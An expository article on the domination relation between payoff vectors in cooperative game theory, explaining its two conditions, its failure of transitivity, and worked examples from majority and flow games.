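# Von Neumann and Morgenstern's domination relation in cooperative games

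## Coalitions, their worth and the payoff vectors to be compared

Domination is a relation between payoff vectors in cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can obtain by acting together. A payoff vector lists what each player gets. One vector dominates another when some group can obtain for its members what the first vector gives them, and every member gets more in the first than in the second. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced the relation in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) and used it to define their solution, a set of payoff vectors that game theorists now call a stable set. The core, which became the more widely used concept, consists of the vectors that no other vector dominates, at least in the games that most of the theory deals with.

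### Players, coalitions and worth

A cooperative game has a finite set N of players. Any non-empty subset S of N is a coalition, so three players can form seven coalitions: each player alone, the three pairs, and N itself, the grand coalition. The game is cooperative because the players can make binding agreements, which let a coalition form explicitly, earn a payoff as a unit and divide it among its members. Without such agreements, players may still work together when it benefits them, as Strass notes in *Cooperative Games* (2026), a set of university lectures, but they cannot enforce each other's promises.

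The description of a cooperative game gives each coalition S a single number, its worth v(S), which is the total payoff that S can secure by itself. It leaves out nearly everything else about the situation, including who moves first, what each player knows and which actions each player can take. The function v is the characteristic function of the game, and by convention v(∅) = 0.

How these numbers are derived depends on the situation. Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, derive them for a market and for a vote, among other cases. In the market, the worth of a coalition is the largest total its members can reach by trading their own goods among themselves. In a majority vote among n players, a coalition with more than n/2 members can pass whichever alternative it prefers, so its worth is the highest total that any available alternative gives its members. A smaller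 coalition must accept what the others choose, so its worth is the lowest such total. "Secure" is therefore meant cautiously, and Laplace Mermoud (2024), in *On the formation of steady coalitions*, likewise reads the worth as what the members can acquire in the worst case. In the oldest derivation, which is similarly cautious, S plays a two-person zero-sum game against all the remaining players, and v(S) is the value of that game.

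A single number can describe a coalition's prospects only if the members can split it in any way they please. Von Neumann and Morgenstern get this by assuming that all participants aim at money, which they suppose to be perfectly divisible, freely transferable and identical with whatever satisfaction each participant wants. Kaneko and Wooders find two separate assumptions here. One concerns the players' tastes. If a is an outcome and m a gain or loss of money, player i's utility must have the form

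U_i(a, m) = u_i(a) + m,

so that an extra unit of money adds the same amount of utility whatever the outcome and however much money the player already holds. The other concerns the rules, which must allow the players to pay one another. Either assumption can hold without the other.

Their example of a vote illustrates the second assumption. Three players choose by majority between two policies. Policy A gives players 1 and 2 a utility of 10 each and player 3 nothing. Policy B gives player 3 a utility of 15 and the others nothing. The rule for votes gives v(N) = 20, v({1,2}) = 20, v({1,3}) = v({2,3}) = 15, and 0 for each player alone. If the players may pay each other, they can reach the payoff vector (5, 5, 10) by passing policy A and having players 1 and 2 each give 5 to player 3. If the rules forbid payments, the only possible vectors are (10, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 15), and the characteristic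 function describes the situation incorrectly.

Kaneko and Wooders treat v(S) only as the limit of what the members of S can jointly have. The assumption about tastes does not imply that one player's satisfaction is comparable with another's, though the adding-up in v(S) can give that impression. Kaneko and Wooders also warn that the assumption is plausible only when the payments in the game are small relative to the players' incomes, since a large transfer would change how much the payer values a further unit of money.

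Most of the theory adds one more condition. A game is superadditive when two disjoint coalitions lose nothing by merging:

v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S ∪ T) whenever S and T have no member in common.

Superadditivity is usually accepted because a merged coalition can always go on doing what its two parts did separately. Kaneko and Wooders include the condition in their definition of a game, while Laplace Mermoud requires only that v(∅) = 0. Superadditivity could fail if large groups were costly to run. Where it holds, splitting N into separate coalitions never yields more than v(N) in total, so v(N) is the natural amount to divide. The condition does not apply to coalitions that overlap, such as {1,2} and {1,3}. Both may have a high worth, but player 1 cannot be in both at once.

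### Preimputations and imputations

A payoff vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ) lists the payoff xᵢ of each player i, and x(S) is the sum of the payoffs to the members of S. In the vote just described, the vector x = (5, 5, 10) has x({1,2}) = 10, half of what players 1 and 2 could secure together.

A preimputation is a payoff vector x whose payoffs add up to v(N), written x(N) = v(N). Preimputations always exist, because one can give the first n − 1 players any amounts and let the last player's payoff, negative if need be, make up the difference. An imputation is a preimputation that gives each player at least what that player can get alone, so xᵢ ≥ v({i}) for every i. Imputations exist exactly when the worths of the single players add up to no more than v(N). Superadditivity guarantees this, but without it there may be no imputations, as in a two-player game where each player is worth 1 alone and the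 two are worth only 1 together.

Papers differ on which of the two sets to compare. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compare imputations, and so does *Applying Abstract Argumentation Theory to Cooperative Game Theory* (2019). Several recent papers define domination between preimputations instead. Laplace Mermoud (2024), in *Projection onto the core*, treats every preimputation as a possible state of the game, including states that some player would refuse. Preimputations are attractive partly because they fill a whole plane (or its higher-dimensional counterpart) with no boundary, which suits work on how a division might change over time. Laplace Mermoud (2025), in *Attraction of the core and the cohesion flow*, also rescales each game so that v(N) = 0, which makes the sum of two preimputations another preimputation.

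The choice between imputations and preimputations makes a limited difference, because a preimputation that is not an imputation gives at least one player less than that player can get alone, and the player can object to it without an ally. With the larger set, however, a theory has to account for more vectors, and a result proved for one set does not automatically hold for the other.

### The majority game

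The standard small example has three players who divide one dollar by majority vote. Any two of them can pass a division and so control the whole dollar, and one player alone controls nothing:

- v({1}) = v({2}) = v({3}) = 0
- v({1,2}) = v({1,3}) = v({2,3}) = 1
- v({1,2,3}) = 1

Kaneko and Wooders point out that side payments are not a concern in this game. The players vote on divisions of the dollar, so they can reach any imputation by voting for it. The game is superadditive. A pair is worth 1, the remaining player is worth 0, and all three together are worth 1. Superadditivity does not apply to two different pairs, because they always share a member.

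In a game where three players divide a dollar and a player alone gets nothing, the imputations are the vectors with x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1 and no negative entry. They form an equilateral triangle. At the corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), one player takes everything. Along the side opposite player 1's corner, player 1 gets nothing and the other two divide the dollar, with an even split (0, 1/2, 1/2) at the midpoint. The centre is the equal division (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A player's payoff is proportional to the distance from the side opposite that player's corner. Moving straight towards the side where player 3 gets nothing therefore takes money from player 3 and gives it to the other two in equal parts. The preimputations make up the entire plane containing the triangle. Outside the triangle, at least one player pays in, as in (3/2, −1/4, −1/4).

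The 1944 book presents the game in a zero-sum form, in which a pair that forms takes one unit from the player left out. A single player then has a worth of −1, a pair has 1 and the grand coalition has 0. The two versions differ only in their units, since multiplying every payoff in the dollar version by 3 and subtracting 1 from each player gives the zero-sum version. For example, (1/2, 1/2, 0) becomes (1/2, 1/2, −1). *Applying Abstract Argumentation Theory to Cooperative Game Theory* includes the more general fact that multiplying all payoffs by one positive number and adding a constant to each player's payoff maps the imputations of one game onto those of the other and leaves every domination between them unchanged.

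### The search for a single best imputation

Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted to know what rational behaviour means for people whose results depend on one another. A full answer would give each participant rules for every situation that might arise, including those in which other people behave irrationally. Since each participant cares about only one quantity, these rules can be summarised by how much the participant can get by behaving rationally. An imputation lists these amounts for all participants. The simplest theory one could hope for would pick out one imputation in every game, and von Neumann and Morgenstern say they would have been content with that.

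In a two-player game where one player wins what the other loses, each can guarantee a certain amount by playing sensibly. A player gets exactly that amount if the opponent also plays sensibly, and perhaps more if the opponent blunders.

The hope fails once a game has more than two players or a variable total. Economists already knew that when a single seller faces a single buyer, a two-player game with a variable total, theory can only narrow the price to a range. With three players and a fixed total, any two can gain by combining against the third, and each of the two has to consider that the other may leave for a better offer. Von Neumann and Morgenstern describe a case in which the threat of leaving is enough to change the payments. As an illustration, suppose players 1 and 2 can earn 10 together, which the rules split 8 to 2, while players 2 and 3 can earn 6 together, of which player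 2 would get 4. Since player 2 does better in the second alliance, player 1 gains by giving up 2 units or a little more to keep player 2. The division within the alliance that forms thus depends on an alliance that does not form, and an imputation, which records only the final payments, leaves out part of what determined them.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern concluded from this that a solution would in general have to be a set of imputations. Before saying which sets qualify, they returned to the idea they had abandoned, a single best imputation, and asked what "best" could have meant. Such an imputation would have to be superior to all the others, in a sense that reflects what groups of people can bring about.

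The more familiar standards, total payoff and unanimity, cannot rank imputations. Every imputation shares out the same total, so if one player gains in moving from one imputation to another, some other player must lose. In the majority game, for example, no point of the triangle is better for everybody than any other point.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern imagine a society considering whether to settle all questions of distribution by an imputation y when someone proposes an alternative, x. They call x superior to y if the availability of x is enough to prevent society from accepting y. This happens when "a sufficient number of participants prefer in their own interest x to y" and these participants believe, or would believe if shown the facts, that they can obtain what x offers them. Whether they are right depends on the rules of the game. The participants are to compare only x and y, disregarding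 any third imputation that might later upset x. Because "superior" has so many other associations, von Neumann and Morgenstern use a technical term instead and say that x dominates y.

In the three-player majority game, players 1 and 2 can propose (1/2, 1/2, 0) against the equal division (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Both prefer it, and their two votes are enough to pass it. Player 1 would like (1, 0, 0) even better but can't pass it alone, and neither of the other players would support it.

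In other games, counting votes does not settle what number is "sufficient". In the choice between policies A and B, policy A with no payments gives y = (10, 10, 0). Players 2 and 3 both prefer (5, 11, 4). They can obtain their shares by passing policy B, which gives player 3 a payoff of 15, and having player 3 pay 11 of that to player 2. They do not have to provide player 1's 5, because the comparison covers only their own shares. Players 2 and 3 also both prefer (0, 12, 8) to y, but their shares there total 20, and they can raise at most 15. The informal account covers this difference between the two proposals with the phrase about obtaining what x offers, but leaves open how to check the phrase against the characteristic function.

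## The two conditions: the coalition can afford the payoff and every member gains

Von Neumann and Morgenstern give the exact definition in section 30.1.1 of their book, where an inequality replaces the phrase about obtaining what x offers. A coalition S can obtain its share of x if that share adds up to no more than the worth of S. For payoff vectors x and y, x dominates y via S when both of these conditions hold:

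- x is affordable for S, meaning x(S) ≤ v(S);
- x improves on y for S, meaning xᵢ > yᵢ for every member i of S.

x dominates y if it does so via at least one coalition. The words "affordable" and "improves" come from Laplace Mermoud. The older literature calls S "effective" for x when x is affordable for S. The definition has otherwise hardly changed, and Strass still teaches it with the same two inequalities.

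In the vote between policies A and B, the proposal (5, 11, 4) dominates (10, 10, 0) via {2,3}, but (0, 12, 8) does not, because it gives players 2 and 3 more than they can secure together.

The coalition must also have at least one member. As *Applying Abstract Argumentation Theory to Cooperative Game Theory* notes, domination via the empty set would hold between any two imputations. The empty set would pass both tests because its share and worth are both 0 and it has no member who could fail to gain.

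### What each condition excludes

Whether a coalition can obtain its members' payoffs in x on its own depends only on x and the game, while whether every member gains depends only on x and y. For x to dominate y, both conditions must hold for the same coalition.

Without the affordability condition, any two different imputations x and y would dominate each other. Their totals are equal, so each gives some player more than the other does, and a single player counts as a coalition. In the majority game, player 1 could overturn (0, 1/2, 1/2) by demanding the whole dollar, despite having only one of the three votes. Aumann, in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, describes affordability as the requirement that the coalition's preference be "not idle".

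Affordability alone also fails, because it ignores whether the coalition's members gain. In the majority game, every pair can afford its share of every imputation, because no pair's share exceeds 1. For example, players 2 and 3 can afford their share of (1, 0, 0), which is nothing. Without the improvement condition, (1, 0, 0) would therefore dominate (0, 1/2, 1/2) via {2,3}, even though players 2 and 3 would lose everything by the change and so have no reason to use their votes to make it. Again every imputation would dominate every other, and this time it would also dominate itself.

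The two conditions work against each other. A coalition finds it easier to improve on y the more x gives its members, and easier to afford x the less x gives them. Adding up the members' payoffs gives

y(S) < x(S) ≤ v(S).

A coalition S can therefore dominate y only if y gives it less in total than it can secure. The difference v(S) − y(S) is the shortfall of S at y. A search for a vector that dominates y can skip every coalition without a positive shortfall. Whether each remaining coalition can dominate y depends on the game, and the exact relation between domination and the core depends on whether they all can.

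### A flow game with four players

Laplace Mermoud illustrates domination with a flow game. The players a, b, c and d own the pipes of a network. Each pipe has a limited capacity, and the worth of a coalition is the largest flow its pipes can carry from the source to the target. All four players together can carry 10 units. Their current payoffs, y = (1, 4, 4, 1), come from an earlier agreement, and the capacities may have changed since then. The proposed payoffs are x = (2, 3, 3, 2). Coalitions missing from the table have a worth of 0.

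| Coalition S | v(S) | y(S) | x(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a,b} | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| {a,d} | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| {b,c} | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| {a,b,c} | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| {a,b,d} | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| {a,c,d} | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| {b,c,d} | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| {a,b,c,d} | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Only {a,d} has a shortfall at y. Its pipes can carry 4 units without anyone else's help, and its members receive 2. The check that x dominates y via {a,d} takes three lines:

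- Affordability: x({a,d}) = 2 + 2 = 4, and v({a,d}) = 4.
- Improvement for a: 2 > 1.
- Improvement for d: 2 > 1.

Players b and c each drop from 4 to 3, which has no bearing on either condition.

The same construction works in any superadditive game. If a coalition S has a shortfall v(S) − y(S) at y, we can split the shortfall into positive parts, one for each member, and add each part to that member's payoff in y. The members now have v(S) in total, and each has gained. The players outside S divide the remaining v(N) − v(S) in any way that gives each at least what that player can get alone. There is enough for this because, by superadditivity, v(S) plus the amounts the outsiders can each get alone is at most v(N).

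In the flow game the shortfall is 2, and splitting it equally gives a and d one extra unit each. An unequal split, such as (1.2, 3, 3, 2.8), also works. The outsiders' payoffs can be divided differently too. The vector (2, 6, 0, 2) dominates y via {a,d}, although b gains 2 units and c loses everything, and it is unclear who would have chosen that division.

A coalition need not recover its whole shortfall either. The vector (1.5, 3.5, 3.5, 1.5) gives each of a and d more than y does, and their total of 3 units is within the 4 they can obtain on their own. But they are still 1 unit short, so they could object again. Laplace Mermoud chooses (2, 3, 3, 2) so that a and d have no further complaint, and the last column of the table shows that no other coalition has one.

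### Single players and the grand coalition

When only imputations are considered, x can never dominate y through the grand coalition or through a single player. The payoffs in x and y both add up to v(N), so x cannot give every player more. A single player i already gets at least v({i}) in y, so any larger payoff in x would exceed what i can secure alone.

The other is a coalition with a single member i. Affordability would require xᵢ ≤ v({i}), improvement would require xᵢ > yᵢ, and y, being an imputation, has yᵢ ≥ v({i}). Putting these together gives

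v({i}) ≥ xᵢ > yᵢ ≥ v({i}),

which is impossible. An imputation already gives each player whatever that player could get by walking away alone, so a player who wants more needs an ally.

In a game with n players, this leaves 2ⁿ − n − 2 coalitions to check. A four-player game has ten, made up of six pairs and four trios, and a three-player game has only the three pairs. A two-player game has none, so no imputation dominates another.

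The argument about the grand coalition also applies to preimputations, since they add up to v(N), but the argument about single players does not, because it relied on yᵢ ≥ v({i}). Any preimputation that gives some player i less than v({i}) is dominated by one that gives i exactly v({i}) and adjusts the other players' payoffs to keep the total. In the majority game, for example, (1, 0, 0) dominates the preimputation (3/2, −1/4, −1/4) via {2}, since player 2 can get 0 alone and 0 > −1/4.

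Grabisch and Sudhölter (2020), in *Characterization of TU games with stable cores by nested balancedness*, define domination for all payoff vectors, including those that do not add up to v(N). On this wider set, one vector can dominate another even via the grand coalition N. The equal division of the dollar, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), dominates (1/4, 1/4, 1/4) via N because everyone gains when the unused quarter is divided. Domination via N is impossible among preimputations only because they exclude divisions that waste part of v(N).

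### What a vector dominates via one pair

Domination in a three-player game can be shown on the triangle of imputations. In the majority game, x dominates y via {1,2} exactly when y₁ < x₁ and y₂ < x₂, because x never gives players 1 and 2 more in total than their coalition can obtain. Player 1 gets x₁ everywhere on the line through x parallel to the side opposite player 1's corner, and less on the far side of the line from that corner. Similarly, player 2 gets x₂ on the line through x parallel to the side opposite player 2's corner, and less beyond it. The imputations where both players get less than in x fill a parallelogram with one corner at x and the opposite corner at (0, 0, 1), where player 3 takes everything. The two edges that meet at x are excluded because on each of them one of the two players gets exactly as much as in x.

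The parallelogram covers a fraction 2x₁x₂ of the triangle. This is 2/9 for the equal division and 1/2 for (1/2, 1/2, 0), the most that any imputation can dominate via a single pair. An offer of (0.9, 0.1, 0) also splits the whole dollar between players 1 and 2, but its region covers only 0.18 of the triangle because player 2 prefers it only to imputations that pay player 2 less than 10 cents. At (1, 0, 0) the region is empty, since no imputation pays player 2 less than zero.

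Affordability restricts domination when a pair is worth less than all three players together. *Applying Abstract Argumentation Theory to Cooperative Game Theory* uses a game in which a single player is worth 0, any pair is worth 10 and all three players are worth 20. Players 1 and 2 can afford their share of an imputation x only if x₁ + x₂ ≤ 10, so x must give player 3 at least half of the total to dominate anything via {1,2}. The equal division gives each pair 13⅓, which no pair can afford, so it dominates nothing. The vector (5, 5, 10) dominates the imputations y with y₁ < 5 and y₂ < 5, which make up one eighth of the triangle. Affordability therefore determines whether x dominates anything via a pair, and the requirement that both members gain determines which imputations it dominates.

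### Why "no more than", and why every member must gain

The first condition is an inequality, so x may give the coalition less than its worth. In the game where pairs are worth 10, the vector (12, 4, 4) dominates (20, 0, 0) via {2,3}, although players 2 and 3 get 8 in total and could have had 10. If the condition required equality, (12, 4, 4) would not dominate (20, 0, 0), even though both players gain and a pair that can secure 10 can also secure 8. Aumann explicitly assumes that a coalition that can achieve certain payoffs for its members can also achieve smaller ones.

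The vector (12, 4, 4) dominates (20, 0, 0) because players 2 and 3 can secure 4 each on their own, and each prefers 4 to 0. They would probably propose (10, 5, 5) instead, but domination is a comparison of two given vectors, not a prediction of which one a coalition would propose.

The improvement condition requires every member of the coalition to gain. A weaker version would require only that no member lose and at least one gain. Take the division (2/3, 1/3, 0) in the majority game and the alternative (2/3, 0, 1/3). Player 3 gains from the change and needs player 1's vote, but player 1 gets 2/3 either way and has no reason to switch, so the alternative does not dominate the original division. Under the weaker condition, each division would dominate the other, the alternative via {1,3} and the original via {1,2}.

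Player 3 could win player 1 over with a very small payment, which is the natural defence of the weaker condition. But the payment produces a different vector, such as (0.67, 0, 0.33). Players 1 and 3 both get strictly more there than in (2/3, 1/3, 0), so the new vector dominates the original division under the strict condition too, and the same objection to that division still applies.

In any superadditive game with transferable payoff, an imputation that is undominated under one version of the definition is undominated under all of them, whether affordability uses ≤ or =, and whether every member of the coalition must gain or only one must gain while none loses. Suppose x dominates y via S under any of these four versions. At least one member of S gains and none loses, so y(S) < x(S). The coalition can afford x, so x(S) ≤ v(S), and therefore y(S) < v(S). S cannot be the grand coalition,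 whose total is the same in x and y. Dividing the whole shortfall v(S) − y(S) among all the members of S, as in the flow game, gives an imputation in which S receives exactly v(S) and every member receives strictly more than in y. This imputation dominates y under the strictest version, which requires equality and a strict gain for every member, and therefore under all four.

The difference lies in which vector dominates. Both choices can therefore alter which sets are stable, because a stable set must contain a dominating vector for each imputation outside it, and no member of the set may dominate another.

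Some recent work uses different conditions from von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Karmokar and Mishra (2026), in *von Neumann-Morgenstern stable sets in job matching problems*, study labour markets in which each firm hires a team of workers and shares with them the surplus the team produces. One outcome dominates another if some firm and the workers it hires in the first outcome all get at least as much as in the second, and at least one of them gets strictly more. The firm and its team must also divide exactly what they produce, and money cannot pass between firms.

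In Karmokar and Mishra's model, the equals sign ensures, as the ≤ version does not, that two outcomes never dominate each other if they assign the same workers to the same firms. Each firm and its team have the same surplus to divide in both outcomes, so one member can gain only if another loses. By contrast, in the game where pairs are worth 10, (10, 5, 5) dominates (12, 4, 4) via {2,3}, even though that pair's worth covers its payoffs in both outcomes. Karmokar and Mishra also don't limit outcomes to imputations. They keep every outcome in which no firm or worker gets less than zero, including those that waste some of the possible surplus, because they see no reason in their setting to assume efficiency in advance.

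### Changing the units of payoff

The rescaling that links the dollar and zero-sum versions of the majority game leaves domination unchanged because it preserves each of the two conditions. Multiply every worth by a positive number K and add a constant cᵢ for each player, so that

v′(S) = K·v(S) + c(S),

where c(S) is the sum of the constants of the members of S. Change the payoffs in the same way, x′ᵢ = K·xᵢ + cᵢ. Then x′(S) ≤ v′(S) means

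K·x(S) + c(S) ≤ K·v(S) + c(S),

and after subtracting c(S) and dividing by K this is x(S) ≤ v(S). Likewise x′ᵢ > y′ᵢ reduces to xᵢ > yᵢ. Both conditions hold after the change exactly when they held before it, and via the same coalitions. The vector x′ is an imputation of the new game exactly when x is an imputation of the old one, by the same arithmetic.

The constants may differ between players. If player a in the flow game also receives 5 units from an unrelated source, every coalition that contains a is worth 5 more. The current payoffs become (6, 4, 4, 1) and the proposal becomes (7, 3, 3, 2). Players a and d now need 9 units and can secure 9, and each still gains one unit.

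The multiplier K, on the other hand, must be the same for every player. Rescaling each player's payoffs separately would not affect the improvement condition, which compares each player's payoff only with that player's own payoff in another proposal. But the affordability condition adds different players' payoffs together, so they must stay on a common scale. Doubling only player d's payoffs, for example, would raise the combined payoff of {a,d} in the proposal from 4 to 6, and no single change to v({a,d}) would give the right answer for every proposal. A unit given up by a would become two units for d, so the limit on the pair's combined payoff would depend on how they split it.

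Because the relation survives these changes, theorists usually choose the units that make the arithmetic easiest. Setting

K = 1/(v(N) − Σ v({i})) and cᵢ = −K·v({i})

gives each single player a worth of 0 and the grand coalition a worth of 1. The formula works whenever v(N) exceeds what the players can get separately. If the two amounts are equal there is only one imputation, and nothing to compare it with. In the game where pairs are worth 10 and all three players 20, K is 1/20 and the constants are 0. The pairs are then worth 1/2, and the domination of (20, 0, 0) by (12, 4, 4) becomes the domination of (1, 0, 0) by (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

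### When players cannot transfer payoff

When the members of a coalition cannot move payoff freely among themselves, the test x(S) ≤ v(S) no longer works. Aumann replaces v(S) by a set, V(S), containing the payoffs that S can achieve for its members. The definition of domination then needs only one change. The vector x dominates y via S when

- the part of x that belongs to the members of S lies in V(S), and
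- xᵢ > yᵢ for every member i of S.

Transferable payoff is the special case in which V(S) contains every payoff that gives the members of S at most v(S) in total. Ray, in *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*, starts from the same general description but includes in V(S) only the payoffs that are efficient for S, which is similar to replacing ≤ by =. Aumann includes all smaller payoffs as well. He also assumes that each V(S) is closed and convex, and that two disjoint coalitions can achieve together whatever they can achieve separately (superadditivity for sets).

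What S can achieve may depend on what the outsiders do, so Aumann distinguishes two meanings of "can achieve". In the stricter one, S has a single joint plan that guarantees its members their payoffs in x whatever the outsiders do. In the looser one, S can respond to each plan of the outsiders in a way that secures those payoffs, but the response may vary with the plan. He shows that the two meanings differ, so the same rules of play can lead to two different domination relations.

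In the vote between policies A and B, whether policy A's result, (10, 10, 0), is dominated depends on transfers. If the rules forbid payments, players 2 and 3 can no longer reach (5, 11, 4). They can only pass one of the two policies or agree to choose between them by lot. None of these options gives player 2 more than the 10 from policy A, so player 2 will not join an objection to it. The same is true of player 1, and player 3 cannot pass anything alone. Nothing therefore dominates (10, 10, 0), and it dominates policy B's result, (0, 0, 15), via {1,2}.

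Without transfers, the choice between a strict and a weak gain also affects which vectors are undominated. Suppose the vote is between policy A and a policy C that yields (10, 12, 0). Player 2 prefers C, player 1 is indifferent, and player 3 gets nothing either way. If transfers were possible, players 1 and 2 could pass C and divide the gain to reach (11, 11, 0). Without them, player 2 cannot give player 1 a reason to switch, so A's result is undominated under the strict condition but dominated by (10, 12, 0) under the weak one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of stable sets can start from either relation. *Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions to cooperative games without side payments* (Aumann and Peleg, 1960) extended the theory to games without transfers.

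## Why domination does not rank payoff vectors

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had hoped for a best imputation, one that would dominate all the others and be dominated by none. They describe the natural way to look for one, which is to start with any imputation, move to one that dominates it, then to one that dominates the second, and so on. If each new imputation also dominates all the earlier ones, there is a fair chance in most practical problems that the search stops at an undominated imputation or approaches one. Whether the search works depends on what kind of ordering domination is.

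No payoff vector dominates itself, because some player would have to receive more than their own payoff in that vector. Domination is therefore irreflexive in every game and for every coalition. The other properties expected of an ordering hold only in part.

### One coalition at a time

Suppose that x dominates y via a coalition S and y dominates z via the same coalition. Because x dominates y via S, the members of S can obtain their payoffs in x on their own. Every member i of S also has xᵢ > yᵢ > zᵢ, so x dominates z via S. Domination via a single coalition is therefore transitive. It also has no cycles, because each move to a dominating vector gives every member of S more, so no member can return to an earlier payoff.

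Even domination via a single coalition S does not fully rank payoff vectors. In the majority game, neither (0.7, 0.3, 0) nor (0.3, 0.7, 0) dominates the other via {1,2}, because player 1 prefers the first and player 2 prefers the second.

Nor does the search have to stop. *Applying Abstract Argumentation Theory to Cooperative Game Theory* constructs an endless chain in the game where a pair is worth 10 and all three players 20. In those units it begins

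(0, 0, 20), (1⅔, 1⅔, 16⅔), (2½, 2½, 15), (3, 3, 14), …

and each vector dominates the one before it via {1,2}. The chain closes in on (5, 5, 10), which players 1 and 2 can just afford and which dominates every vector in the chain. This is the harmless way for a search to go on forever. The gains eventually become minute, and the same paper asks whether players 1 and 2 would still care enough about them to defect.

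*Characterizing Von Neumann-Morgenstern Stable Sets in Infinite Sets* (2026) points out that an infinite set may have no undominated element even if the relation on it has no cycles. For example, if larger numbers dominate smaller ones, every number below 1 is dominated by another number below 1.

### A cycle in the majority game

Transitivity fails once different coalitions can act in turn. Suppose players 1 and 2 of the majority game have agreed on (0.5, 0.5, 0).

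- (0, 0.6, 0.4) dominates (0.5, 0.5, 0) via {2,3}, since 0.6 > 0.5 and 0.4 > 0.
- (0.45, 0, 0.55) dominates (0, 0.6, 0.4) via {1,3}, since 0.45 > 0 and 0.55 > 0.4.
- (0.5, 0.5, 0) dominates (0.45, 0, 0.55) via {1,2}, since 0.5 > 0.45 and 0.5 > 0.

Any pair can obtain its combined payoff under any imputation in this game, so every step meets the feasibility condition. Each of the three steps benefits everyone who takes part in it, yet together they return the players to where they began. If domination were transitive, the first two steps would make (0.45, 0, 0.55) dominate (0.5, 0.5, 0). But only player 3 prefers (0.45, 0, 0.55), and (0.5, 0.5, 0) dominates it.

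Because of the cycle, no scoring of imputations can always give the dominating vector the higher score. Each of the three vectors would need a higher score than the next one in the cycle, so each would need a higher score than itself.

Treating two imputations as equally good when neither dominates the other does not produce a ranking either, because two imputations can both count as equal to a third while one dominates the other. In the majority game, neither (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) nor (0.5, 0.5, 0) dominates the other, because player 1 is indifferent and the other two disagree. The same is true of (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.1, 0.5), where player 2 is indifferent. Yet (0.5, 0.5, 0) dominates (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) via {1,2}.

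A cycle can arise only if no player belongs to all the coalitions involved, because a player who did would gain at every step and so could never return to their starting payoff. In the example, each player is left out once and loses their entire payoff at that step.

### Two vectors that dominate each other

The shortest possible cycle has two vectors, each dominating the other. It cannot occur in the majority game, where any two pairs share a player, but it can with five players. Let the worth of a coalition be the number of the pairs {1,2} and {3,4} that it contains. Each of these pairs is then worth 1, all five players together are worth 2, and player 5 adds nothing to any coalition. Compare

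x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and y = (0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6).

Players 1 and 2 get 0.5 each in x and 0.2 each in y. Their total in x is 1, which they can secure on their own, so x dominates y via {1,2}. By the same arithmetic, y dominates x via {3,4}.

No superadditive game with fewer players has such a pair of imputations. Suppose x dominates y via S and y dominates x via T. The two coalitions are disjoint, because a common member would have to prefer each vector to the other. They also cannot include everybody. If they did, the payoffs in y would add up to y(S) + y(T). But y(S) < x(S) ≤ v(S), and y(T) ≤ v(T), so

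v(N) = y(S) + y(T) < v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(N),

where the last step uses superadditivity. This is a contradiction, so at least one player is outside both coalitions. Each coalition also needs at least two members, because a single player cannot dominate one imputation with another. That makes at least five players.

In the example, player 5 receives 0.6 in both vectors while contributing nothing, which leaves the other four with 1.4 of the 2 units they can produce. They could end the conflict by taking (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0), which dominates x via {3,4} and y via {1,2}.

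The number five depends on both assumptions. Without superadditivity, four players are enough. If {1,2} and {3,4} are each worth 1, all four players together are worth only 1.4, and every other coalition is worth 0, then deleting player 5 from x and y preserves both dominations. Among preimputations, three players are enough, because a single player can then object. In the majority game, the preimputations (0, −1, 2) and (−1, 0, 2) dominate each other, the first via {1} and the second via {2}.

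### Endless improvement without a cycle

A search can also fail without cycling. Laplace Mermoud gives a second flow game, with players a, b and c. The pairs {a,b} and {a,c} can each carry 8 units, {b,c} can carry 4, all three players together can carry 12, and a single player can carry nothing. The current payoffs are (2, 5, 5), so {a,b} and {a,c} each receive 7, which is 1 unit less than each can carry.

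If a and b insist on (2.5, 5.5, 4), they get their 8 units, but a and c now have only 6.5. Any vector that dominates (2, 5, 5) via {a,b} has the same problem, because it gives b more than 5 and so leaves less than 7 for a and c. Laplace Mermoud concludes that no vector can both dominate (2, 5, 5) and satisfy every coalition, although some vectors, such as (6, 3, 3), do satisfy every coalition.

More steps do not help. Suppose b and c each have at least 4, as they do at the start.

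- The pair {b,c} cannot improve on this, because it is worth only 4.
- If a and b make the next move, they can afford at most 8 of the 12 units, so c still has at least 4.
- Player b has to gain from the move and so ends with more than 4. This leaves a and c with less than 8, and they can object.

The same argument applies with b and c exchanged, so every move leads to a position from which some pair can move again. The players never return to an earlier position, because a takes part in every move and gains from each one.

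Domination is not transitive in this sequence. The vector (3, 4, 5) dominates (2.5, 5.5, 4) via {a,c}, and (2.5, 5.5, 4) dominates (2, 5, 5) via {a,b}, but (3, 4, 5) does not dominate (2, 5, 5) because only a gains. The moves may converge to (4, 4, 4), which satisfies every coalition, but this limit does not dominate the starting vector (2, 5, 5), which b and c both prefer. In the earlier chain, where the same pair moved every time, the limit dominated every vector before it.

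### The conclusion von Neumann and Morgenstern drew

Von Neumann and Morgenstern warned in section 4.4 of their book that without transitivity "any attempt to reach an 'optimum' by successive improvements may be futile". They attributed the lack of transitivity to the coalitions, since the one that prefers x to y may have no member in common with the one that prefers y to z. Nothing then follows about x and z, and z may even dominate x through a third coalition. In the majority game, the problem arises even though the coalitions overlap. Coalitions {1, 2} and {1, 3} share player 1, but player 1 alone cannot secure a positive payoff.

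Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered whether a theory should try to remove this "annoying complication" and decided that it should not. In their view, imputations correspond to states of society, and dominations to the ways one state can upset another. They therefore called cyclical upsets "a most typical phenomenon in all social organizations", which a theory must account for. They support this claim with analogies rather than historical cases, so it is better read as a reason for allowing cycles than as evidence of how common they are.

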